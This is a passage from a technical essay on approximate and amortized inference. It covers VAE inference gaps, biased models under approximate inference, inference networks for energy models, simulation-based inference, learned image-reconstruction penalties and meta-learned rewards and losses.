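The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log q(z|x) − log p(z|x) over samples from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so L never exceeds log p(x). Neither log p(x) nor the KL term is easy to compute, but their difference, L, is the average of log p(x, z) − log q(z|x) over samples from q, which requires only the two networks.

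The decoder thus defines an inner objective over distributions q, which is minimized by the true posterior, and the encoder replaces the inner solver. If the encoder is perfect, the KL term is zero and training only maximizes the probability of the data. Otherwise, training can also raise L by changing the decoder so that its posteriors are easier for the encoder to express.

### The cost of a correlation

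Suppose that the posterior of two latents is a Gaussian with correlation ρ, while the encoder has to treat them as independent. The best it can do is output the right means and shrink each variance by a factor of 1 − ρ². The remaining gap is

KL = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.9 this is −0.5 ln(1 − 0.81) = 0.83 nats. (A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) A model without the correlation therefore scores better on the training objective unless it fits the data worse by more than 0.83 nats per example. More data does not change this, because the total fit and the total gap both grow in proportion to the number of examples.

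If the decoder is linear with Gaussian noise, the posterior has the same shape for every x. If the latents are also independent standard Gaussians under p(z), rotating them by 45 degrees removes their posterior correlation without changing p(x). The data cannot determine the orientation of the latents in such a model, so the encoder's restriction determines it. If the decoder is nonlinear, the posterior's shape can vary between inputs, and a single rotation may not remove the correlation for every input.

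In other models, removing the correlation makes the fit worse. Let z₁ and z₂ be an object's position at two successive moments, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be their correlation. Each measurement adds independent noise with variance 1. The posterior correlation is then r/(2 − r²). The table shows the loss for four values of r when the true correlation is 0.9 and the data are unlimited.

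| r in the model | Posterior correlation | Loss of fit (nats) | Gap (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Training settles at r = 0.39, where the total is lowest. Someone who read the learned parameter would conclude that the object moves far more erratically than it does. *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (Turner and Sahani, 2011) studied biases of this kind in an older method that alternates between improving q and improving the model.

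### How large the gap is in practice

In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) split the gap into two parts. The approximation gap is what remains when q is the best distribution of the permitted kind, such as the best independent Gaussian. The amortization gap is the additional loss from using the encoder's output instead of that best distribution. They measured the amortization gap by optimizing the mean and variance separately for each image.

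With independent Gaussians, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortization gap 1.34 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The gaps were 3.06 and 4.22 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and 14.75 and 37.47 on a simplified version of CIFAR-10, where most of the combined gap came from the encoder's errors.

The approximation gap was small partly because the decoder had adapted to q, the approximate posterior. Cremer and colleagues showed this by also training VAEs with a more flexible q, which passes Gaussian samples through further networks to produce more complex distributions. They then fitted both kinds of q to each trained model.

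| | Trained with independent Gaussian | Trained with flexible q |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: log p(x) | −89.80 | −88.94 |
| MNIST: gap for best independent Gaussian | 1.43 | 24.60 |
| MNIST: gap for best flexible q | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST: log p(x) | −97.47 | −97.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST: gap for best independent Gaussian | 3.06 | 35.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST: gap for best flexible q | 1.45 | 1.69 |

The two Fashion-MNIST models fit the data almost equally well, but an independent Gaussian describes the posteriors of one much better than those of the other. The data therefore left the posteriors largely undetermined, and the choice of q during training influenced which ones the model learned. Switching to a weaker solver after training lowers the bound only slightly if the model learned with that solver, but greatly if it did not. A better optimizer for the same kind of q can only raise the bound.

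The size of the effect depends on how training begins. In the runs above, Cremer and colleagues left out the term that rewards a spread-out q at first, then phased it in. Without this schedule, the gaps of 24.60 and 35.05 nats shrank to 2.73 and 2.92, respectively, so a flexible q permits complex posteriors but does not guarantee them. The large gaps may also be somewhat overestimated, because the search for the best Gaussian started from the same point for every image and may have missed better ones.

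A more powerful decoder adapts more easily to its inference network. The approximation gap fell from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that q is flexible enough for the data, because the decoder may have learned posteriors that q can fit easily.

Enlarging the encoder reduced the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. However, the encoders overfitted more than the decoders, so part of such a gain may disappear on new images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) instead proposes restricting the encoder on purpose. Because the two networks train together, a less expressive encoder biases the generative model towards simple posteriors, which can also keep that model from overfitting.

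Another approach keeps the encoder but uses its output only as a starting point. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes methods that refine q for each example with further optimization steps. This reduces the amortization gap, but if q still treats the latents as independent, the objective penalizes correlations between them as much as before.

The encoder also restricts q when it receives only some of the observations, a case that *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) studies in models of sequences. If an encoder receives past but not future observations, for example, it must return the same q for two sequences that differ only later on. For the same reason as with correlations, training then favours models in which the later observations carry little information about the current latent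 state.

### When the wrong model predicts better

A biased model can be an advantage if predictions also rely on approximate inference. For example, SATNet's approximate solver solved more puzzles with its learned numbers than with the true rules. *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model* (Wainwright, 2006) proved a result of this kind for Markov random fields, models in which neighbouring variables on a network influence one another.

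In his setting, each of N nodes has a hidden label, and the label determines the Gaussian distribution from which the node's value Z comes. In one example, the two Gaussians have means −1 and 1. The observer sees only

Y = αZ + √(1 − α²) W

where W is noise and α runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a perfect observation). The task is to estimate Z with the smallest mean squared error. The best estimate requires the probability of each label given all the observations, which is generally too expensive to compute on a large network with loops. Wainwright therefore used a message-passing algorithm that solves a convex approximation of the problem.

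He fitted the model with the same algorithm, choosing the parameters for which its output matches the label frequencies in the training data. Even with unlimited data, these parameters generally differ from the true ones.

The advantage is easiest to see at α = 0, when the observation contains no information. Suppose a label has a probability of 0.7 of being the one with mean 1, so the best estimate of Z is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Fitting the parameters ensures that the algorithm returns exactly 0.7. With the true parameters, nothing corrects the algorithm's error. If it returns 0.8, for example, the estimate becomes 0.6.

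Wainwright's theorem limits how far the error of the fitted model can exceed the best possible error. For two labels, the excess is at most

E[ min(1, L‖γ‖/√N) · √(Σₛ |g₁(Yₛ) − g₀(Yₛ)|⁴ / N) ]

Here γ is the change that the observations make to the model's parameters, and L limits how differently the exact and approximate calculations can respond to that change. The functions g₁ and g₀ give the estimate of Z for each of the two labels. The fitted model is close to optimal at both extremes of α, because γ vanishes as α approaches 0, and g₁ and g₀ agree as α approaches 1, where the observation determines Z whatever the label. The true parameters have no such guarantee near α = 0, so whenever the algorithm gets the label probabilities wrong under the true parameters, the fitted model is better over some range of noisy observations.

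In an experiment on a grid of 64 nodes, the fitted model had lower error than the true parameters up to an α of about 0.40. Above that, the true parameters did slightly better.

The theorem assumes unlimited training data and the same algorithm for fitting and prediction. With exact inference, no model can beat the true one. Using the same algorithm for both steps is not enough. When Wainwright fitted and predicted with ordinary belief propagation, a related algorithm without the convexity, the error was up to 50 percent above the optimum on strongly connected grids. The convex version remained stable there, and the theorem requires that stability because L must be finite.

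The benefit also depends on which quantities the approximation gets wrong. In the example of the moving object, an independent Gaussian has the wrong variances but the right means, so someone who only wants to estimate the positions can use the true r = 0.9 without losing accuracy. The mean squared error is 0.373 with the true value and 0.426 with the learned r = 0.39. Training compensated for the wrong variances, which the position estimates do not use, and made the means worse.

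### Energies trained with an inference network

The structured prediction energy networks of Belanger and McCallum use gradient descent to search for a low-energy answer. *Learning Approximate Inference Networks for Structured Prediction* (Tu and Gimpel, 2018) replaced the descent with an inference network A, trained to output low-energy answers. This network has the same role as a VAE's encoder but returns one answer instead of a distribution.

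They trained the energy with the same hinge loss as Belanger and McCallum, but a second network, F, took over the search for wrong answers that raise the loss. F learns to find wrong answers with low energy, and the energy learns to lower the loss by assigning those answers more energy and the right answer less. After training, F becomes the starting point for A, which is trained further on the energy alone so that wrong answers are no longer rewarded.

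Tu, Pang and Gimpel (2019) explain why this training was unstable in *Improving Joint Training of Inference Networks and Structured Prediction Energy Networks*. The loss is zero when the energy separates right answers from wrong ones, but also when F is so poor that all its answers have high energy. In the second case, F receives no gradient and cannot improve. When they used this loss without additional terms to label parts of speech in Twitter messages, training failed. It succeeded when they let the loss fall below zero for F but not for the energy.

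The two networks also have to learn at similar speeds. F lagged behind when it got one update per energy update, and the energy lagged behind when F got 50. Five updates gave a better balance.

The inference network's accuracy is not clear evidence that the energy is right. To speed up training and improve accuracy, Tu and colleagues add a loss that compares the network's predicted labels directly with the correct ones. The network can therefore learn the task partly from the correct labels, and it might be accurate even if the lowest-energy answer were wrong.

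A direct test would replace the trained network with an independent search for low-energy answers. Tu and Gimpel (2019), in *Benchmarking Approximate Inference Methods for Neural Structured Prediction*, compared both approaches on three labelling datasets where exact inference was possible. Inference networks gave a better trade-off between speed, accuracy and search error than gradient descent, and were faster than exact inference at similar accuracy. Starting gradient descent from the network's answer improved the results further.

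These results show that a network can minimize an existing energy well and that further optimization can help. But as *An Exploration of Arbitrary-Order Sequence Labeling via Energy-Based Inference Networks* (2020) notes, the energies were pretrained, so they had not adapted to the networks. Joint training could produce a different result, because the hinge loss raises the energy of only the answers that F outputs. If gradient descent started from A's answer and reached lower energy but more errors, the energy would have false minima that F had not found.

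### Inputs unlike the training data

Joint training makes it hard to tell whether an error comes from the model or from the inference network. Simulation-based inference separates the two, because scientists write the model themselves as a simulator. The inference network trains on simulated data to infer the parameters that produced the data. The simulator stays fixed during training, so it cannot adapt to the network.

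The network may still fail on real data that the simulator does not reproduce well. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of inference, notes that a converged MCMC sampler returns the model's own posterior even for unusual data, whereas a network can drift towards an answer that reflects its training data and architecture. The library therefore includes checks of whether the features the network extracts from real data are typical of those it extracts from simulations.

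These checks can miss a wrong simulator. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) describes a test in which the data came from a pendulum whose swings fade as exp(−0.1t), while the simulator included no damping. The features recorded the damping mainly as a smaller amplitude, so the data resembled ordinary simulations of a pendulum with smaller swings and did not necessarily look unusual. The method under test is meant to learn the simulator's error from unlabelled observations, but these contained nothing that could identify the error. Correcting it would require further information, such as measurements with known parameters.

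Networks can also fail on familiar data. *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (2026) reports that an early version of a network scored almost perfectly while ignoring its input. All the training examples from the same simulated process had the same target, so the best strategy was to memorize one answer per process. The researchers discovered this when they replaced the inputs with random noise or zeros and the predictions did not change. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) studies networks that first summarize the data and then infer the parameters. Training can get stuck at the connection between the two parts, and the paper introduces a diagnostic that shows which part is at fault.

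Self-consistency training reduces the dependence on simulated data. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) applies it to comparing competing models. If q is the exact posterior, then by Bayes' rule log p(x, z) − log q(z|x) equals log p(x) for every z, so q is wrong if the difference varies with z. Checking this does not require the true z, so training can include real observations as long as p(x, z) can be evaluated. This brings the network closer to the posterior of the given model, but it would not correct the pendulum's parameters, because the exact posterior of the undamped model is also wrong.

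## Image reconstruction: is a learned penalty a description of images?

In image reconstruction, as in simulation-based inference, researchers usually know how the data arise. A CT scanner measures how strongly an object absorbs X-rays along many lines, and a moving camera blurs a scene in a way that physics predicts. Both fit the equation

y = Ax + noise

where x is the unknown image, y is the measurements and A is a known matrix, the measurement operator. Recovering x from y is called an inverse problem. It is hard because many images may fit the same measurements, or because a little noise in y may change the answer greatly.

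The traditional remedy is to minimize

½‖y − Ax‖² + φ(x)

The first term measures disagreement with the data, and the penalty φ, also called a regularizer, is high for implausible images. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (Shlezinger, Eldar and Boyd, 2022) gives the standard derivation. Let p(x) be the prior, the probability of each image before any measurement, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance v. The most probable image given y then minimizes this objective with φ(x) = −v log p(x). Researchers learn penalties from photographs and scans, and the formula suggests that we could convert such a penalty back into a statement about which images are common.

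### How iterations became layers

A well-known handwritten penalty favours sparse answers, which are mostly zeros. It describes y as a combination of a few columns of a matrix D, called the dictionary, by minimizing

F(z) = ½‖y − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of z. This is the Lasso problem, and a standard solver, ISTA, repeats the step

z ← S(z − (1/L)Dᵀ(Dz − y), λ/L)

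The first argument of S is a gradient step on the data term, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. The function S then moves each entry towards zero by λ/L, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is at most λ/L.

In 2010, Gregor and LeCun unrolled this loop into a network, with one layer for each step. As Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, describe it, their network LISTA (learned ISTA) has a fixed number of layers of the form

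z ← S(W₁y + W₂z, θ)

With W₁ = Dᵀ/L, W₂ = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/L, the layer is an ISTA step. Training adjusts these values so that a few layers give a better answer than the same number of ISTA steps.

Later networks for medical scans and photographs unroll other algorithms in the same way, often with a learned penalty. Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, explain that such networks are considered interpretable because each layer corresponds to a step of an algorithm that people designed from knowledge of the problem. The architecture has this correspondence, but the trained matrices W₁ and W₂ need not come from any D and λ. If they don't, the layers are not ISTA steps on any Lasso objective.

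### The penalty behind the best estimate

If the network reaches the lowest possible mean squared error, its output is the posterior mean, the average of all images weighted by their probability given y. An average of plausible images can itself be very implausible. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, showed that when the task is to remove Gaussian noise, the posterior mean nevertheless always minimizes an objective of the traditional form, with a penalty that generally differs from −v log p(x).

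A signal with only two possible values shows the difference. Let x be +1 or −1 with equal odds, and let y = x + noise. The odds of +1 against −1 after observing y are exp(2y/v), which makes the posterior mean tanh(y/v). At the minimum of ½(y − x)² + φ(x) the slope is zero, so φ′(x) = y − x. The minimum has to be at x = tanh(y/v), or equivalently y = v artanh(x), and therefore

φ′(x) = v artanh(x) − x

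The table shows where this penalty is lowest. The last column gives the ratio p(1)/p(0) inferred by assuming φ = −v log p. The true ratio is infinite because the signal is never 0.

| Noise variance v | Penalty is lowest at | Inferred p(1)/p(0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | ±0.96 | 1.36 |
| 0.25 | ±0.9993 | 3.69 |

At v = 1, the penalty is lower at 0 than at either value the signal can take. It must allow values in between because the best estimate for y = 0.5 is 0.46. With less noise, the posterior mean is usually close to +1 or −1, and the minima of the penalty move there. The penalty changes from row to row while the signal stays the same, so the penalty depends on the noise as well as the signal.

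Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators*, warn against this "reverse reading" of penalties as priors and show that the data term can be misread too. If y is a photon count with Poisson noise, the posterior mean still minimizes a squared distance plus some penalty, so a squared distance in the objective does not prove that the noise was Gaussian.

People make the same mistake with handwritten penalties. They often take the Lasso's penalty to mean that the entries of the signal are Laplacian, because −log p for a Laplacian distribution is an absolute value plus a constant. Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, cite a proof that the Lasso can do badly on such signals. With random measurements, a plain least-squares solution does better unless the number of measurements exceeds roughly 15 percent of the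 number of unknowns. The Lasso's penalty is useful because it produces many zeros, whereas a Laplacian signal has almost none.

### New noise and new measurements

If φ were −v log p, a user could adapt it to a new noise level by multiplying it by the new variance and dividing by the old one. This rule gives poor results for the two-valued signal. Rescaling the penalty for v = 1 to v = 0.25 gives an estimate of 0.88 at y = 1, but the correct estimate is 0.9993. The error is larger when the penalty for v = 0.25 is rescaled to v = 1. An observation of y = 0.1 then gives an estimate of 0.996, but the correct estimate is 0.10 because the probability of +1 is only 55 percent.

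*Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?* (Liu, 2026) proves that this problem is general. If a signal is bounded and not constant, no single penalty gives its posterior mean at two noise levels when only the weight of the data term changes. The theorem covers penalties with many minima or jumps, and it applies to images because pixel values are bounded. For the two-valued signal, the penalty fails because dividing it by v leaves a term −x²/(2v), which changes with the noise. By contrast, a Gaussian signal is unbounded, and one quadratic penalty works for it at every noise level.

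Reusing a penalty at a different noise level can still add little error. Liu used the penalty for variance 2 on the two-valued signal at variance 3, which added 0.0026 to the mean squared error, or about a third of one percent of the lowest possible error of about 0.74. A compromise penalty, matched to a variance of about 2.42, added less than 0.0006 at both levels. Liu also cites earlier work that rescaled learned penalties to new noise levels and came close to the best possible estimates. A learned penalty may therefore work well under moderate changes in noise even though it is not a prior.

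The penalty also depends on the measurement operator A, as Gribonval and Machart found when they extended the 2011 result to general operators. If A misses part of the image, many penalties give the same reconstructions. Suppose a scanner measures only some pixels. The posterior mean fills in each missing pixel with a value that depends only on the estimates for the measured ones. The penalty can then include any extra term that is zero at that value and positive elsewhere, whether it penalizes other values strongly or hardly at all. A user who adds a noisy measurement of the missing pixels needs the right strength, but no amount of training with the old scanner can determine it. The cost vectors on the unit square were ambiguous for a similar reason, and there too a new constraint revealed the difference.

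### What the layers of a trained network do

These results concern ideal estimators. For trained networks, the first question is whether their layers still minimize anything.

Ablin and colleagues give conditions under which LISTA's do. They use layers of the form

z ← S(z − αWᵀ(Dz − y), βλ)

with a learned matrix W and learned numbers α and β in each layer. Suppose that, as the network gets deeper, the parameters of its last layers converge and its output approaches the Lasso solution for every input in a suitable set. Then αW/β converges to D, which makes the last layers ordinary ISTA steps with a learned step size. The reason is that a layer must leave a finished solution unchanged. For inputs near a single column of D the solution is known exactly, and leaving all of these solutions unchanged forces W to line up with D. In a 40-layer network on a small problem, W did line up with D in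 the deep layers.

The outer loss in this experiment was F itself, so the network was trained directly to minimize the Lasso objective. Most researchers instead train such networks to match known answers, which can lead the network away from minimizing F even if it learns only step sizes. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) shows this for ISTA, where the step sizes learned from known answers failed to minimize the objective. The theorem also gives little information about early layers, and many reconstruction networks have only five to ten layers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, review other attempts to explain trained LISTA networks and note that each is limited to a specific objective or algorithm.

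Hadou and colleagues examined the intermediate layers of unrolled gradient descent on a least-squares problem. They replaced each step with a small trainable network and trained the whole to output the solution. On a test example, the estimate moved in seemingly random and even opposite directions, then jumped close to the solution in the last one or two layers. When they added noise at the third layer, the final estimate was further from the solution than the starting point, whereas ordinary gradient descent recovered from the same disturbance. The outer loss depends only on the last layer's output, so training did not require the earlier layers to make progress.

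To fix this, the researchers constrain each layer during training to reduce, on average, either the slope of the objective or the distance to the solution by a set fraction. They prove that networks meeting these constraints repeatedly come close to an optimum, and the constrained network withstood the added noise. But the constraints use a known objective or known solutions, so meeting them makes the layers behave like a solver but isn't evidence that a learned penalty is right.

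With a learned penalty, an unrolled network also has the fault of the energy networks trained through ten steps of descent, which became inaccurate when run for longer. Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, write the unrolled step as

x ← x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax) − ηR(x)

where R is a neural network that stands in for the slope of the penalty. They trained such networks for MRI reconstruction and then changed the number of steps. Quality dropped markedly on either side of the number used in training, and running the network until it converged gave poor images.

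Their alternative, an equilibrium network, has no fixed number of steps. It returns an image that another step would leave unchanged, and training uses implicit differentiation at that point. The user can stop early to save time or continue for a better image, and can switch to a faster way to find the equilibrium. Gilton and colleagues report higher accuracy than unrolled networks across several reconstruction problems. The network must have an equilibrium that the iteration can reach, and designs that aim for stability, such as *i-DEQ* (2026), continue to appear.

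The equilibrium network thus does well on solver independence, but it may have no inner objective. At equilibrium, Aᵀ(y − Ax) = R(x). This is the condition for a minimum only if R is the gradient of some penalty, which a neural network generally isn't. For example, in two dimensions, R(x₁, x₂) = (−x₂, x₁) points anticlockwise around the origin. If it were the gradient of a penalty, the penalty would increase all the way around an anticlockwise circle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Solver independence is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned an interpretable penalty.

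### An anomaly that the network removed

Errors in what a network has learned about images matter most when a new image is unusual. Moeller, Möllenhoff and Cremers (2019), in *Controlling Neural Networks via Energy Dissipation*, give an example from simulated CT scans. They deliberately overfitted a network to one image of a walnut, then tested it on the same walnut with a small white blob added. The network's image was very clean but lacked the blob. Plain gradient descent on the data term gave a noisy image that clearly showed the blob, so the measurements did contain information about it. The network's image was still the best of these reconstructions by the usual measure of image quality. Overfitting to a single image exaggerates the danger, but a scan with a rare tumour poses the same problem.

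Moeller and colleagues' own method separates the objective from what the network learns. The objective E is only the handwritten mismatch with the data. A network proposes the direction d of each step, and its last layer adjusts d to satisfy

⟨d, ∇E⟩ ≥ ζ‖∇E‖

for a fixed positive ζ. Every proposed direction then leads downhill, and a search over step lengths ensures that the mismatch keeps falling. Trained on the same walnut without the blob, this network reconstructed the blob.

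In such a system, the knowledge about images is in the solver. The researchers show this with the equation u₁ + u₂ = 5, which has infinitely many solutions. Gradient descent from zero goes straight to the nearest one, (2.5, 2.5), while their network, trained on examples near (0, 5), moves towards (0, 5). E describes how the measurements work but not which images are likely, so applying a different solver to E would lose everything the network had learned.

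### Networks that guarantee a penalty

In *What's in a Prior?*, Fang, Buchanan and Sulam (2023) express what is learned about images as a penalty whose value can be computed. They start from the proximal operator of a penalty R, which takes a noisy image y and returns the image x that minimizes ½‖y − x‖² + R(x). Many solvers for inverse problems alternate between fitting the data and applying this operator. Since it acts like a denoiser, researchers often replace it with a trained denoising network, but that network may not be the proximal operator of any penalty.

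A theorem by Gribonval and Nikolova provides the guarantee. A continuous function f is the proximal operator of some penalty exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function ψ. Fang and colleagues therefore build a network whose output ψ(y) is always convex in y, by keeping certain weights nonnegative and using suitable activation functions. They use its gradient f as the denoiser and call the result a learned proximal network. The penalty follows from

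R(f(y)) = ⟨y, f(y)⟩ − ½‖f(y)‖² − ψ(y)

To evaluate the penalty of a given image x, they first find the y for which f(y) = x, which is a convex problem.

The guarantee alone does not turn the penalty into a prior. In the two-valued example, tanh(y/v) is the gradient of the convex function v ln cosh(y/v), and the formula returns exactly the penalty derived above, which at v = 1 is lowest at 0. Fang and colleagues therefore also change the outer loss. Their proximal matching loss is, up to constants,

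−exp(−‖f(y) − x‖²/γ²)

When γ is small, only answers very close to the true image earn a reward, so the best strategy is to return the most probable image instead of the average. As γ approaches zero, the ideal denoiser is provably the proximal operator of −v log p. In practice, training stops at a small positive γ.

A penalty that describes the signal correctly can give less accurate estimates than one that doesn't. For the two-valued signal, the most probable answer is the sign of y at every noise level. The corresponding penalty is zero at +1 and −1 and infinite elsewhere, which describes the signal correctly. But at v = 1 this estimator has a mean squared error of 0.63, compared with 0.45 for tanh(y). Training with squared error as the only outer loss would therefore not select this penalty.

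Fang and colleagues first tested the method on a Laplacian signal, for which the right penalty is the absolute value. Training with squared or absolute error gave the wrong penalty, but training with proximal matching came close to the right one. Nobody knows the true prior for images, so the researchers checked how the learned penalty behaved on handwritten digits. It rose as they added noise, and it was higher for blends of two digits than for the digits themselves. These are reasonable signs, but many imperfect penalties would behave the same way. A harder test would be to search for strange images with a low penalty, since long sampling runs exposed such faults in image energies.

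The evidence of transfer to new measurement operators is better, because the network learns only from clean images and added noise. Fang and colleagues used the network on CT images, both for reconstruction from incomplete scans and for compressed sensing, which uses far fewer measurements than there are pixels. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels.

| Method | CT reconstruction | Compressed sensing, rate 1/4 | Compressed sensing, rate 1/16 |
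|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier learned penalty, any operator | 33.48 | 37.94 | 29.71 |
| Learned proximal network, any operator | 34.14 | 44.05 | 38.03 |
| Unrolled method trained for the CT operator | 34.76 | – | – |

Training for the specific operator still gave the best CT result, by 0.6 decibels. On blurred face photographs, the learned proximal network came within 0.2 decibels of the best of three other denoisers, even though its architecture has to satisfy the convexity condition.

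Fang and colleagues also prove that ADMM, a common solver, converges with this network when A is linear and a setting ρ is large enough. It converges to a point where the objective, ½‖y − Ax‖² + ρR(x), has zero slope, which need not be its global minimum. Because ρ also sets the strength of the penalty, changing it to make the solver faster changes the problem being solved.

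## Loss functions and rewards learned so that a learner does well

Solvers in image reconstruction adjust the pixels of one image, but an inner solver can also adjust the weights of a neural network, which makes the inner problem the whole training of a learner. People usually write the loss or reward for that training by hand. A meta-learned loss comes from outer training, which runs learners on a candidate loss, scores the trained learners and adjusts the loss to improve the scores. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, formally define this problem using a learner that has found the best parameters for its task, but they treat such a learner as a theoretical ideal. Real learners take a limited number of steps, and the loss that works best for them may differ from the one that describes the task.

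### Rewards for agents with limited abilities

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that bring a high total reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates this reward from the designer's measure of success, called fitness. The optimal reward for a given agent is the one that leads it to the highest expected fitness over a set of environments.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, agents lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, all those that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalized thirst. The best penalty was 0.04. Much larger penalties made agents drink so often that they ate too little. Without the penalty,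 the learning algorithm would eventually have found the optimal behaviour, but not within an agent's lifetime.

The best reward is also misleading to read. It gives 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, as if thirst were good after a meal. Agents were so rarely fed that these two numbers hardly affected the result, so the search only weakly constrained them.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied the agent's limits directly. In one experiment, an agent searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when standing on it, and it does not remember which corridors it has already checked. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward of the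 form

R = β₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards it for doing what it has not done recently.

| Agent | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | – | – | 6.0 |
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0086 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 74.5 |
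| Agent that remembers where it has looked | – | – | 115.3 |

With the designer's reward, the agent ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than an agent moving at random. It probably kept returning to where it had found its first worm, because its model still assigned that place some chance of food and the other corridors none. The novelty term makes the agent visit all three corridors, which largely makes up for its lack of memory. The weight on novelty is almost seven times the weight on food, but this ratio does not reflect the designer's goal.

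The advantage of a different reward should shrink as the agent improves, because a perfect agent already gets the highest possible score with the designer's reward. Another experiment by Sorg and colleagues shows this for agents that see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching the worm can take eight steps, and for agents that planned at least that far, the designer's reward was as good as any other. Agents that planned zero steps ahead moved randomly whatever their reward. At depths in between, a novelty reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning. A perfect planner would do worse with the reward from the table than with the designer's, because it would skilfully pursue novelty. The reward therefore fails the test of solver independence, like the objectives that variational models adapt to approximate inference.

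A learned reward can still transfer to other environments if the agent stays the same. Sorg and colleagues optimized a reward for an agent whose world model was wrong about a dark room, and the resulting reward discouraged the agent from visiting places where its predictions failed. In a new environment, where the agent's model was wrong about a strong wind, the agent got 78 worms per 1,000 steps with this reward. It got 34 with the designer's reward and 81 with a reward optimized for the new environment, while an optimal agent got 83.

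### What outer training tells us about a learned loss

These experiments tried out many candidate rewards. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead improved the reward by gradient ascent during the agent's life. Gradients also make it possible to train a loss function that is itself a neural network. If M is the learned loss, θ its parameters and w the learner's weights, each step of the learner is

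w ← w − α ∂M(y, ŷ; θ)/∂w, with ŷ = f(x; w)

After one or more steps, an ordinary outer loss such as squared error scores the new predictions, and unrolling gives the gradient for θ.

As with any objective that gradient descent minimizes, only the slopes of M along the learner's path matter, not its value. For example, the loss

M = (ŷ − y)² − 10y²

trains every learner exactly as squared error does, because the second term does not depend on the prediction. Yet a correct prediction for y = 0 has a loss of 0, while a wrong prediction of 0 for y = 1 has a loss of −9. A low value of a learned loss is therefore not evidence of a small error.

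Under plain gradient descent, the steepness of M still affects the step length, along with the learning rate α. Most neural networks train with optimizers such as Adam, which largely removes this effect too. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average s of its square, and takes the step

−α m/(√s + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. If M becomes 1,000 times larger, m and √s both become 1,000 times larger and the step hardly changes. The outer loss then constrains the direction of the slopes and their relative sizes, but not the overall scale of M.

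### ML3 and the shape of its losses

*Meta Learning via Learned Loss* (Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) introduces ML3, a method in which the learned loss is a small network with two hidden layers of 40 units. The loss network receives the correct answer and the learner's prediction, but not the learner's weights, so it can train networks of any architecture. Outer training repeatedly restarts from learners with random weights, which provides information about slopes in many places. As with the parabola trained from two starting points, this should make the loss depend less on a single path.

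In a regression experiment, Bechtle and colleagues trained the loss on one sine curve and used it to fit ten others outside the training range. Learners improved faster with it than with squared error. But both used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, so some of the gain may come from the learned loss being steeper, which makes the steps longer. The reinforcement learning results are harder to explain this way. On two simulated robots, training with the learned loss took on average a fifth as many samples as PPO, a standard algorithm, to reach 80 percent of task performance. A loss trained with two-layer networks also worked for networks of other depths.

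The shape of a learned loss is easiest to see when the learner has a single weight. Bechtle and colleagues generated data from y = sin(νx) and had the learner find the frequency ν by adjusting ω in sin(ωx). Squared error has many local minima in ω, so gradient descent often gets stuck. They trained one loss with squared error as the outer loss and another with (ω − ν)², the squared distance from the true frequency. The second learned loss was convex in ω and gave the best results, while learners using the first still got stuck in local minima. The convexity therefore came from the extra information in the outer loss. Once trained, the convex loss guided learners towards the true frequency using only the data.

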